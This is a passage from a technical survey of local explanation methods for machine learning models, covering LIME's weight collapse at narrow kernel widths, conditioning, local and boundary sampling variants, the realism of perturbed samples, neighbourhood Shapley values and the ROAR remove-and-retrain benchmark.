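$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is $n$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. The first row of LIME's data is the original input, according to the documentation, and it has a weight of 1. At a kernel width of 0.25, every other sample has a far smaller weight. The regression must then estimate 20 coefficients from 1,000 samples that have an effective sample size of 1.

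| Kernel width | Weight, one patch off | Weight, ten off | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 993 |

These figures are for 20 patches and 1,000 draws plus the original. At a width of 1, all 1,000 draws together weigh only about 0.5, half as much as the original alone, even though that width looks harmless in the second column.

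In this situation the ridge penalty determines the fitted coefficients. Suppose that every draw has at least two patches off and that the squared errors are around 0.1. Tan and colleagues calculate that the weighted error, averaged over the 1,000 draws, is then at most about $10^{-15}$. On the same scale, a single coefficient of 0.1 adds $10^{-5}$ to the penalty. Setting that coefficient to zero therefore reduces the total loss far more than any improvement in fit could.

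How strongly the penalty shrinks a coefficient depends on the total weight of the samples, $W$, and on how much the feature varies among them. If $v$ is the feature's weighted variance and the features are uncorrelated, then

$$\phi_{\text{ridge}} = \phi_{\text{unpenalised}}\cdot\frac{Wv}{Wv+\lambda}$$

At a width of 0.25, $Wv$ grows by about $10^{-13}$ per draw. LIME would need about nine trillion draws for the penalty to shrink the coefficients by only half, but only about a million distinct patterns exist.

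Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from each run using the Jaccard index (the number of patches two lists share, divided by the number in either). At a width of 0.25, the index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their 20 patches. The surrogate's $R^2$ was close to zero because the surrogate was nearly constant. Removing the weights made the rankings more stable. Removing only the penalty helped only a little, because the samples still didn't determine the coefficients.

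*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports the same failure on a table of wine measurements. The paper explains one prediction of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) at several kernel widths. At a width of 0.1, almost all of the weight was on the explained wine itself, and every coefficient was zero. Widths of 0.75 and 100 gave nonzero coefficients but ranked the features differently. LIME's premise is that a complicated model looks simple up close, so the narrowest kernel should have given the most accurate surrogate.

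### The condition number

A regression is badly conditioned when small changes in the data can cause large changes in the coefficients. The **condition number** measures this sensitivity, and Tan and colleagues derive the matrix it depends on.

Multiplying a fair coin toss by a weight of $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ for "off" is equivalent to tossing a biased coin. After weighting, each patch is on with probability

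$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

independently of the others. The regression without an intercept uses the matrix of average products of the features. A feature times itself averages $p$, and two different features average $p^2$, so the matrix is

$$M = p(1-p)\,I + p^2\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The all-ones vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $p(1-p) + dp^2$. Every vector whose entries sum to zero has eigenvalue $p(1-p)$. The ratio of the two is the condition number:

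$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{dp}{1-p} = 1 + d\,e^{1/\sigma^2}$$

For 20 patches, this is 21 without weighting and 55 at a width of 1. At 0.25 it is about $1.8\times10^{8}$.

The eigenvector with the large eigenvalue corresponds to the sum of the coefficients. The data determine this sum well because nearly every effective sample is the whole image, whose score the sum has to reproduce. The small eigenvalue corresponds to the differences between coefficients, which the data determine poorly, even though the explanation relies on these differences to rank the patches.

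An intercept absorbs the score that all the samples share, so a regression that includes one depends only on how the features vary around their means. Independent coin flips are uncorrelated, so the matrix becomes $p(1-p)\,I$, whose condition number is 1. LIME's released code fits an intercept.

With an intercept, the condition number is 1, but the variance of each column is $p(1-p)$, which is still about $10^{-7}$ at a width of 0.25, so all 20 coefficients are equally hard to estimate. The formula also describes the limit of infinitely many draws. With 1,000 draws, the weighted matrix is close to zero in every direction, and the condition number doesn't show this because the ridge penalty adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. The resulting problem is well conditioned, but its solution is close to zero for every patch. A low condition number can therefore coexist with a fit to one data point,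 so anyone checking a LIME fit should also look at the effective sample size and the column variances.

### What the released code computes

Most users of LIME's image code don't encounter this collapse, because the code uses cosine distance by default rather than Euclidean distance. The documentation lists the other defaults as a width of 0.25 and 1,000 samples. Cosine distance compares the directions of two patterns. Between the original and a pattern with $k$ of $d$ patches on, it is $1-\sqrt{k/d}$, which is at most 1 for any number of patches.

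The kernel is gentler too. LIME's documentation calls it only "exponential", but DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, from an explanation toolkit that builds on LIME's own fitting class, gives LIME's kernel as the square root of the formula in step 5. The root halves the exponent. The effect on the 20-patch image at a width of 0.25 is

| Distance and kernel | Weight, one patch off | Weight, ten off | Effective sample size |
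|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, no root (GLIME's formula) | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1 |
| Euclidean, with root | 0.0003 | 10⁻³⁵ | 1 |
| Cosine, with root (released defaults) | 0.995 | 0.50 | about 890 |

With the released defaults, the 1,000 draws have a total weight of about 500, and a ridge penalty of 1 shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%.

Tan and colleagues set the distance to Euclidean, citing the original LIME paper. *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood*, from the SLDS statistics group at LMU Munich, also reports that Ribeiro and colleagues recommended Euclidean distance for images and cosine for text. GLIME's analysis is therefore correct for LIME with the paper's recommended distance and the software's default width. It doesn't explain unstable results from the image code run with all its default settings. Those results come from using too few samples for the number of patches, or from a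 model that isn't close to linear over the patterns LIME draws.

The collapse can still happen when someone changes the distance without changing the width, or uses other software. Xplique, a toolkit from the DEEL research project, uses Euclidean distance with a default width of 45. Its documentation warns that a width that doesn't suit the size of the input will push all similarities towards 0, "leading to poor performance or NaN values".

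LIME's default settings avoid the collapse by making the fit barely local. An image with half its patches missing still gets half the weight of the original. For tables, the default width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns. With this width, the square-root kernel and on/off features, a row that differs from the original in every column still has a weight of 0.41.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) show in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that, with a wide neighbourhood, LIME can capture a model's overall shape instead of its behaviour near the input. They trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points, which have a curved class boundary, and ran LIME with default settings on three points in different places. The surrogates' boundaries had similar slopes at all three points, although the forest's boundary ran in different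 directions near them. Features that mattered everywhere masked the influence of features that mattered only near one of the points.

Tuning the kernel width alone doesn't solve the problem, because a wide kernel misses local behaviour and a narrow one leaves too little data. Researchers have therefore changed how LIME draws its samples.

### Drawing the samples locally

The most direct fix for collapsing weights is to remove them. GLIME-Binomial, one of the methods Tan and colleagues propose, draws samples using the biased coin tosses from the derivation above and counts them all equally. With unlimited samples it gives the same answer as LIME, but it converges with fewer because it doesn't query the model on images whose LIME weights are practically zero.

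The gain is large but partial. Tan and colleagues prove that LIME's coefficients come close to their limit once the number of samples is of the order of

$$d^5\,2^{4d}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}$$

while for GLIME-Binomial the corresponding number is

$$d^5\,e^{4/\sigma^2}$$

This bound is from the paper's appendix, and the main text states a looser one for LIME. Sampling locally removes the factor that grows exponentially with the number of patches, but leaves the factor that depends on the kernel width, which is about $6\times10^{27}$ at a width of 0.25. The bounds give sufficient sample sizes, and fewer samples may be enough, but they show that sampling locally doesn't make a very narrow kernel workable.

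At a width of 0.25, the coin switches each patch off with a probability of about $10^{-7}$. For an image with 50 patches, 1,024 draws would switch off an average of 0.006 patches in total. Nearly every sample would be an exact copy of the original, and a regression on identical copies returns the same coefficients for any random seed.

With 1,024 samples, GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard index was 0.998 at a width of 0.25, 0.725 at a width of 1 and 0.661 at a width of 5. Stability was highest where, by the method's own formula, the samples contain almost no information about the model, so the 0.998 can't be evidence that the explanation is right.

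With unlimited samples, if the features are independent and the regression has an intercept, each coefficient is the average score with the feature on minus the average score with it off. In the loan example, a short credit history (H) and high utilisation (U) add 4 points only when they occur together, so the coefficient of H is $4p$, where $p$ is the probability that U is on. The coefficients of the delinquency (D) and the inquiries (Q) remain 3 and 2.5.

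| Kernel width | H | U | D | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

The top row is the Shapley vector that equal weights produced earlier, and the bottom row is the one-at-a-time vector that concentrated weights produced. Between them, the order of the reasons changes at a width of about 0.95. Taking more samples can't settle which width is right, because each row is the exact solution to a different fitting problem.

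The last row also suggests a method that uses fewer model queries. For a 20-patch image, occlusion computes the one-at-a-time vector exactly with 21 queries, so that width doesn't require random sampling. LIME with Euclidean distance fails at that width with 1,000 queries.

### Changing the features by small amounts

With on/off patterns, even the nearest sample to the original is missing a whole patch. Tan and colleagues measured the distance from LIME's ImageNet samples to the original image at about 0.7 times the length of the image's pixel vector. No weighting can fix this, because weighting doesn't produce closer samples.

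Gaudel and colleagues fix this with S-LIME, which can change each feature by a small amount. For images, it blends each patch with black, keeping a random share of the patch's colour between $1-\sigma$ and 1. For tables, it adds Gaussian noise to the original values. All samples have equal weight, so the effective sample size is $n$ at every width. Informative samples are no longer rare at narrow widths, because every sample differs slightly from the original in every feature. If the model is smooth, the coefficients approach its gradient as the width shrinks.

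GLIME-Gauss, from Tan and colleagues, also adds Gaussian noise, which removes the need for a reference. Its Jaccard index stayed between 0.865 and 0.915 at all four widths they tested, with 128 to 1,024 samples. This is better evidence of stability than GLIME-Binomial's 0.998, because these samples do differ from the original.

Gaudel and colleagues compared S-LIME with LIME after choosing the best width for each. On the FordA time-series dataset, the average $R^2$ for a deep network rose from 0.10 with LIME to 0.73 with S-LIME. On small colour photographs, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.69 for another. For one network on handwritten digits, S-LIME did no better than LIME (0.56 against 0.57).

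A linear fit can easily reach an $R^2$ near 1 on a tiny neighbourhood of a smooth function, since any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region. Tests on logistic regressions give stronger evidence, because the coefficients show which features are important. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, S-LIME recovered all of the important features and LIME recovered 52% of them. On a diabetes dataset, S-LIME recovered 100% and LIME recovered 88%.

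The method needs features that can take intermediate values, so Gaudel and colleagues say it can't be defined for text, where a word is either present or absent. The right width also varies between inputs. For three inputs to the same deep network, $R^2$ peaked at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

A harder limit applies to decision trees and random forests, which are piecewise constant. Their score stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so S-LIME with a small width correctly returns a vector of zeros. For the random forest trained on the wine data, LIME returned zeros at a width of 0.1 because it had no data, while S-LIME's zeros at a small enough width would accurately describe the model. Neither vector would explain why the forest classified the wine as it did. Gaudel and colleagues advise using a larger width for such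 models, or a surrogate made of rules.

S-LIME's advantage largely disappears on these models. For decision trees, its recall of the important features was 0.95 on the diabetes data and 0.66 on COMPAS, compared with 0.94 and 0.65 for LIME. This limit matters because trees and forests are common choices for the kind of tabular data lenders use.

### Sampling across the decision boundary

A local sample may also contain only one class, as Laugel and colleagues point out. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, add that when the input is far from the decision boundary, all of its neighbours may fall on the same side. A surrogate trained on labels then has no classes to separate, and any boundary outside the neighbourhood fits perfectly. LIME trains its surrogate on probabilities instead, but this helps only if they vary, and for a confident model they may all be close to 1.

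Drawing more samples near the input, or using smaller perturbations, can make the conditioning worse. Laugel and colleagues instead centre the sampling on a point with a different label. They find this point by searching outwards from the input in growing spheres, then draw samples uniformly around it and fit the surrogate to those samples.

They tested this with random forests on four tabular datasets. For each input, they measured how well the surrogate's scores separated the forest's two classes within a small ball around the input (an AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On a credit-default dataset, LIME averaged 0.67 with its default width and 0.70 with a width tuned for the dataset. Sampling around the boundary raised this to 0.85. On breast-cancer data, the three figures were 0.86, 0.87 and 0.96. Tuning the width helped little, which supports their claim that the location of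 the samples was the main fault. They acknowledge that the test doesn't work when the ball is too small to reach the boundary, because the ball then contains only one class.

ABLE places its samples even closer to the model's decision boundary. It makes 150 noisy copies of the input and runs an adversarial attack on each one, searching for the smallest change that flips the model's label. A second attack starts from the flipped point and flips the label back. The two resulting points lie just on either side of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to all the pairs and uses it as the explanation.

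Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 combinations of dataset and neural network. Its best variant had an average $R^2$ of 0.906, against 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. But they scored each of the older methods on samples from that method's own neighbourhood, so the test samples differed between methods and the size of the gap is hard to interpret. GLIME's failure to improve on LIME is more informative. All six datasets were tables, where LIME's default width grows with the number of columns and the weights don't collapse, so GLIME would have little to fix.

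ABLE's two strongest variants use the model's gradients, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have. A variant that needs only the model's outputs averaged 0.831 and took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME. The points found by an attack also may not resemble any real applicant.

Moving the samples to the boundary also changes what the coefficients mean. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds of default are above 6. The applicant in the loan example is at 9.5. Correcting either the short credit history or the high utilisation alone lowers the score to 5.5, so these two corrected files are the nearest approvals. In the file with the corrected history, high utilisation has no effect, because its penalty applies only together with a short history. A surrogate fitted closely around that file would give utilisation a coefficient of zero, even though correcting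 utilisation in the applicant's actual file lowers the score by 4 points.

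## Do the sampled inputs resemble real ones, and does it matter?

Even with enough samples at the right distance, a local surrogate can learn from applicants, photographs or sentences that never occur. Gruber explains in *LIME and Sampling* that, for tabular data, LIME's Python and R packages estimate one distribution per feature and sample from each separately, so the samples lose all the correlations in the original data. A lender's table could then produce a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of credit history.

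LIME samples each feature independently of the others, so its samples don't reproduce the correlations in real data. Reproducing them would make the samples more realistic, but it would also worsen the regression's numerical conditioning and make the effects of correlated features harder to separate. With independent, standardised features, a regression with an intercept has the ideal condition number of 1. If the sampler reproduces a correlation of $\rho$ between two standardised features, the condition number is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 39 at a correlation of 0.95 and about 1,000 at 0.998.

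### Unlikely inputs and impossible ones

*CHILLI* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) examined the samples LIME drew to explain a model of traffic volume on an English motorway. Because LIME varied the features separately, a sample could combine 03:00 with a rush-hour number of cars. Other samples had a negative number of vehicles, and the model often predicted a negative volume of traffic.

A sampled input can be unlikely, such as a busy road at 03:00, or impossible, such as a negative number of cars. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the two problems separately because a sampler can avoid one and still have the other. The evaluator picks the threshold for calling an input unlikely, whereas an impossible input breaks a stated rule, for example that weekly working hours lie between 0 and 168. Burger calls the share of samples that break such rules *probability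 leakage*.

Burger tested how often perturbation produces unlikely samples by adding Gaussian noise to records of breast tumours, two features at a time. One sampler drew the noise for each feature independently, and the other gave the noise the same covariance as the data. A sample counted as unlikely if it lay farther from the training data than 90% of held-out real records did. For a tumour's radius and perimeter, whose correlation is about 0.998, 66.4% of the independent samples were unlikely, compared with 11.7% of those that preserved covariance. For radius and texture, whose correlation is about 0.31, the choice of sampler made almost no difference, with 7.5% of the independent samples and 7.3% of the others unlikely.

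Preserving the data's covariance did not reduce the share of impossible samples. Burger took five numerical features from the Adult census dataset (age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly hours) and generated 5,000 samples around each of 250 people. With independent noise, 72.9% of samples broke a physical rule, compared with 73.2% when the noise had the data's covariance.

Capital gain and capital loss cause most of these violations. Both are zero for most people, and neither can be negative. Symmetric noise around zero is negative half the time, so adding independent noise to both values makes at least one of them negative in 75% of samples. The average violation rate is slightly lower because some people have a gain or loss above zero. Changing the noise's covariance wouldn't solve the problem, since capital gain alone would still be negative in half the samples. Resampling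 from the 150 nearest real records broke none of the rules.

Burger also ran LIME's own sampler on six Adult features, excluding capital gain and loss, and only 0.2% of its samples broke a physical rule, so the 73% isn't a general rate for LIME. But an anomaly detector flagged 36% of these samples, compared with 10% of held-out real records.

Text and image samples differ from real data too. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) tested statistically whether LIME's samples and similar real examples came from the same distribution. With 20 or more real neighbours for comparison, they found a difference for all 717 newsgroup posts and all 188 photographs. The difference is unsurprising, since LIME deletes words and covers patches of images, and it doesn't show that the explanations were wrong. In some cases, the surrogates fitted worse where the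 difference was larger. Gruber encountered no case in which unrealistic samples spoiled an explanation, and suggested that most models behave smoothly where data are sparse.

### Where to measure the surrogate's error

To test whether unrealistic samples harm a surrogate, we must choose the inputs on which to measure its error. This choice changed the error by a factor of two in another of Burger's experiments, which used a small neural network and data shaped like two interlocking half-moons. Burger picked 50 points on the network's decision boundary and fitted a logistic surrogate around each, using 3,000 samples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The error is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities on 4,500 fresh samples.

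| Distance from the explained point | Share of samples | Error | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The error near the explained point was twice the overall error, but it barely affected the average because only 4.3% of the samples fell there. With five features instead of two, the same noise would put only about one sample in 8,000 that close. At the explained points, where the network's probability was about 0.5, the surrogate was off by 0.19 on average.

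**Target-Model Skill**, in the last column, compares the surrogate $g$ with a simpler predictor $r$:

$$\text{TMS} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(x)-s(x))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(x)-s(x))^2\bigr]}$$

Burger used a constant for $r$, the network's average probability over the fitting samples. This makes the measure nearly the same as $R^2$, except that the constant comes from different samples than the ones used for scoring. The formula also works with a more demanding baseline for $r$, such as another surrogate, and a negative value then means that $g$ does worse than that baseline.

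These results come from a hard case, because a network's probability changes fastest at its decision boundary. Burger also fitted the surrogates without LIME's distance weights, so distant samples dominated the fit. This is the opposite problem from weight collapse, which leaves LIME with almost no data.

### What changes when the samples ignore dependence

Burger tested how dependence between features affects explanations, using a random forest trained on six features from the Adult dataset. For each of 250 people, the reference explanation was a LIME-style surrogate fitted to 1,500 samples drawn from the 150 most similar training records. Burger then shuffled some or all of the columns within those samples, which kept each feature's values but broke the links between features. To measure how much the explanation changes by chance, Burger also drew a fresh set of samples and left it unshuffled.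 Burger tested every surrogate on how well it predicted the forest's output for the same 50 nearest held-out people.

| Samples | Top feature changed | Error on held-out people | Samples flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | n/a | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Fresh draw | 8.0% | 0.0064 | 4.2% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 | 4.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
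| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 | 35.9% |

Shuffling changed the top feature about twice as often as a fresh draw did, but it barely affected the error. For the explained person, the surrogate fitted to fully shuffled samples was slightly more accurate than the reference (an average error of 0.034 against 0.043). However, this was a mild test of unrealistic sampling, because shuffling values among similar people mostly produces plausible people, as the last column shows.

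The loan example shows how an explanation can change while the error stays the same. The model adds 3 to the log-odds of default for a delinquency (D) and 2.5 for recent inquiries (Q). Suppose every past applicant had both or neither. On their files, only the sum of the two coefficients matters, so 3 and 2.5 fit no better than 5.5 and 0. LIME's ridge penalty would favour an equal split, about 2.75 each. A file with a delinquency and no inquiries would reveal the true coefficients, but a realistic sampler would never produce one.

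LIME's own sampler changed the top feature for 90% of people and had nearly three times the error. Burger warns against attributing these results to the missing dependence, because LIME's samples also differ from the others in spread and source population. The test also favours samples drawn from nearby real people, since it scores every surrogate on such people. Burger notes that such a test suits explanations about plausible records, but perhaps not hypothetical ones.

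### Samplers that follow the data

For tables, a simple way to get realistic samples is to sample between real records. Anwar and colleagues' method, CHILLI, picks a training record, favouring those similar to the explained record, and takes a random point between the two. If neither record has a negative number of cars, no point between them does. On 25 inputs from each of two datasets, CHILLI's surrogates had 75% and 58% less error than LIME's. But Anwar and colleagues scored each method on its own samples, and CHILLI's samples lie closer to the explained input, where a linear fit is easier.

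Other samplers use generative models. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) trains one network to generate table rows and another to spot fake ones, then uses the second to discard unrealistic samples. For text, *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variations, whereas LIME would delete words, turning "The movie was bad" into "movie bad".

*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) applies the idea to images. It explains a classifier of hair colour in portraits, using generative models to vary the whole face. Every patch of the image then changes a little, so POMELO replaces LIME's on/off value for each patch with one between 0 and 1 that falls as the patch's pixels change. It then fits LIME's linear surrogate to these values.

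Ademi and colleagues want samples that resemble the training data, stay near the original and still vary enough to change the prediction. These aims conflict, since near-copies of the original are realistic and local but carry little information about the model. To measure resemblance, they calculated how far samples lay from the training portraits in a neural network's internal representation:

| Images | Distance score (lower is more realistic) |
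|---|---|
| Real held-out portraits | 413 |
| Generated by a normalizing flow | 398 |
| Generated by a diffusion model | 415 |
| Patches filled with their average colour | 423 |
| Patches blurred | 496 |
| Patches filled with grey | 611 |
| Unrelated photographs (CIFAR-10) | 640 |
| Patches filled with black | 717 |

By this measure, portraits with blacked-out patches resembled real portraits less than photographs of other subjects did. Black patches also biased the classifier towards "black hair", so a black reference adds evidence for one of the classes instead of removing information. Filling patches with their average colour was almost as realistic as generating new faces and took about 2 seconds per 1,000 samples, compared with 5 for the flow and 35 for the diffusion model.

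It is less clear that POMELO's explanations are more faithful. They overlapped better with hand-drawn masks of the relevant regions, but this overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness. On deletion and insertion curves, each sampler did best when the test filled in missing pixels the way that sampler did, and Ademi and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions from those scores. A result for Integrated Gradients also suggests that realism need not help. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) reports that references made of Gaussian noise matched or beat learned generative paths on images.

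Changing the whole image also gives credit to features that merely accompany the important ones. In an example from Ademi and colleagues, every blond celebrity in a dataset has blue eyes. The generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both, even if the classifier did not use the eyes. They consider this useful for finding spurious correlations in the data, and say that POMELO "explains the model and the underlying data distribution together".

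### Comparing an input with its neighbours

Shapley values have the same problem as LIME when they replace absent features with values from randomly chosen records. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, propose **neighbourhood Shapley values**, which give more weight to records similar to the explained one. The score with only the features in $S$ present becomes a weighted average over reference records $x^{(i)}$:

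$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s\bigl(x_S,\, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-D_i^2/\sigma^2}$$

The features in $S$ keep their values from the explained input, and the others ($\bar S$) take theirs from record $i$. $D_i$ is the distance between record $i$ and the explained input, measured on the replaced features, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the effect with data on a ring. Combining one coordinate from each of two distant points usually gives a point off the ring, while doing the same with two neighbouring points gives one close to it.

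The weights also change what the attribution measures. In a model of daily bike rentals, the temperature on an unusually hot day raised the prediction according to the ordinary Shapley value but lowered it according to the neighbourhood value. Both are consistent with the data. Temperature and rentals have a correlation of +0.47 across all days, but −0.08 among days about as hot as this one. Warm weather attracts more riders, but on days that are already very hot, extra heat no longer increases rentals.

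A wide kernel gives the ordinary Shapley values, and a very narrow one shrinks every attribution towards zero because it compares the input with near-copies of itself. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the attributions over a range of widths, which needs no extra model queries because only the weights change. They warn that estimates are noisy where data are sparse and that distances mean less when there are many features. Another drawback is that the distance includes features the model ignores, so these can still get some credit through their correlation with others.

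### When unrealistic inputs are the right ones

An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature needs to vary that feature while holding its correlates fixed, even if no real applicant has the resulting combination of values. Conditional Shapley values, which fill in absent features realistically, can attribute importance to features the model doesn't use, as they did for the diabetes patients. Marginal Shapley values avoid this by breaking the correlations between features.

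Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the data. On real loan records, they set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, in order of their Shapley values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal order than with the conditional one. For a linear model this result is nearly guaranteed, because a feature's marginal Shapley value, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, equals the drop from setting that feature to its average $\mu_i$.

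Conditional values did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional values spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40. Marginal values worked about as well after training a different model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. This approach took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours.

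*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction. Impossible inputs such as teenage grandmothers may not matter much if the goal is to reconstruct a model's decision boundary. Regulators may also want to know how a deployed model treats cases outside the usual data. Burger accepts such uses but asks researchers to state when they are studying hypothetical inputs. Users may study them without realising it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for tree models, use the marginal approach by default.

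The choice may also matter less to people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of Shapley values, including marginal and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, among them professional fraud analysts. None of the eight made reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation, although explanations made them more confident.

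The main risk of hypothetical inputs is that a model can treat them differently from real ones, and may even be designed to. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested a model of reoffending that used only race when an input looked real and only an irrelevant column when it didn't. KernelSHAP's mixed-up records made the model use the irrelevant column, so that column got part of the credit. Neighbourhood Shapley values, averaged over ten people, gave the irrelevant column no credit and gave race a larger share than KernelSHAP did.

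## Do removal tests measure importance or the model's reaction to damaged inputs?

Removal tests, like LIME, run the model on altered inputs, and many of these are **off-distribution inputs**, unlike anything in the model's training data. If the score falls when a patch of a photograph turns grey, the patch may have mattered, or the model may handle grey patches badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much the second effect can lower accuracy. Their network classified 76.7% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network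 could not use it.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built this comparison into a benchmark called **ROAR** (RemOve And Retrain), which works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
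4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A good ranking should make accuracy fall steeply, because it removes information that the new network can't recover from the other pixels. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues included a random ranking and a filter that marks edges, neither of which looks at the network being explained. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. These are some of the ImageNet results:

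| Ranking | Accuracy without its top 90% (lower is better) | Accuracy with only its top 10% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | **71.0%** |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | **10.4%** | 53.4% |

Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared ranks pixels by their average squared gradient across 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad ranks them by the variance of their gradients across those copies.

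In the first column, the three standard gradient methods do worse than random. The gap depends on how much of the image is removed, and with 10% of the pixels gone, all three are within about half a point of random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, where removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop ranked highest did not reduce accuracy until 70% of all pixels were gone.

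The second column nearly reverses the order, with Guided Backprop moving from worst to best and VarGrad from best to worst. Hooker and colleagues considered the reverse test a poor way to distinguish methods, because most of the results lie close together. But VarGrad's 53.4% is ten points below random, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it found the most informative pixels. The layout of the pixels may explain this gap. A random tenth of the pixels gives a coarse view of the whole picture, while VarGrad's top tenth tends to cover one part of it.

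### A retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different network from the one that produced the attributions. In the loan example, suppose again that every past applicant had either both a delinquency and recent inquiries or neither. If we erase the delinquency from every file and retrain, the new model can add 5.5 points for the inquiries instead of 2.5 and predict exactly as well as before. ROAR would measure no drop in performance, although the delinquency contributed 3 points to the score that the applicant received.

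*GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR tests how well an explanation method finds the key features of a dataset, while a removal test without retraining measures the particular model. Hooker and colleagues' own validation experiment supports this reading. They generated data with 16 features, all of which contained the same large random disturbance and only four of which carried any signal about the label. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they called the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues, however, took this as proof that the test without retraining is misleading.

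However, the linear model does use those 12 features. In a two-feature version, $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $z$ determines the label and $\eta$ is the disturbance. The best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$, so setting $x_2$ to zero ruins the model's prediction, even though $x_2$ alone carries no information about the label. In the 16-feature data, a retrained model can cancel the disturbance using only the four informative features, so it doesn't need the others. The fall in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected what the original model depended on.

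Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy falls under ROAR, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Stable accuracy is harder to interpret, because the pixels may have been irrelevant or other pixels may have carried the same information. Testing at several removal levels helps distinguish these cases, because accuracy drops sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. Hooker and colleagues advise against using basic ROAR for models that ignore some of their features, such as very small decision trees. A retrained tree can switch to a duplicate feature, and a random ranking may then beat the best possible one.

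Retraining also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three retrainings each, which required training 120 networks. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper reports results only for CIFAR-10.

### What the mask gives away

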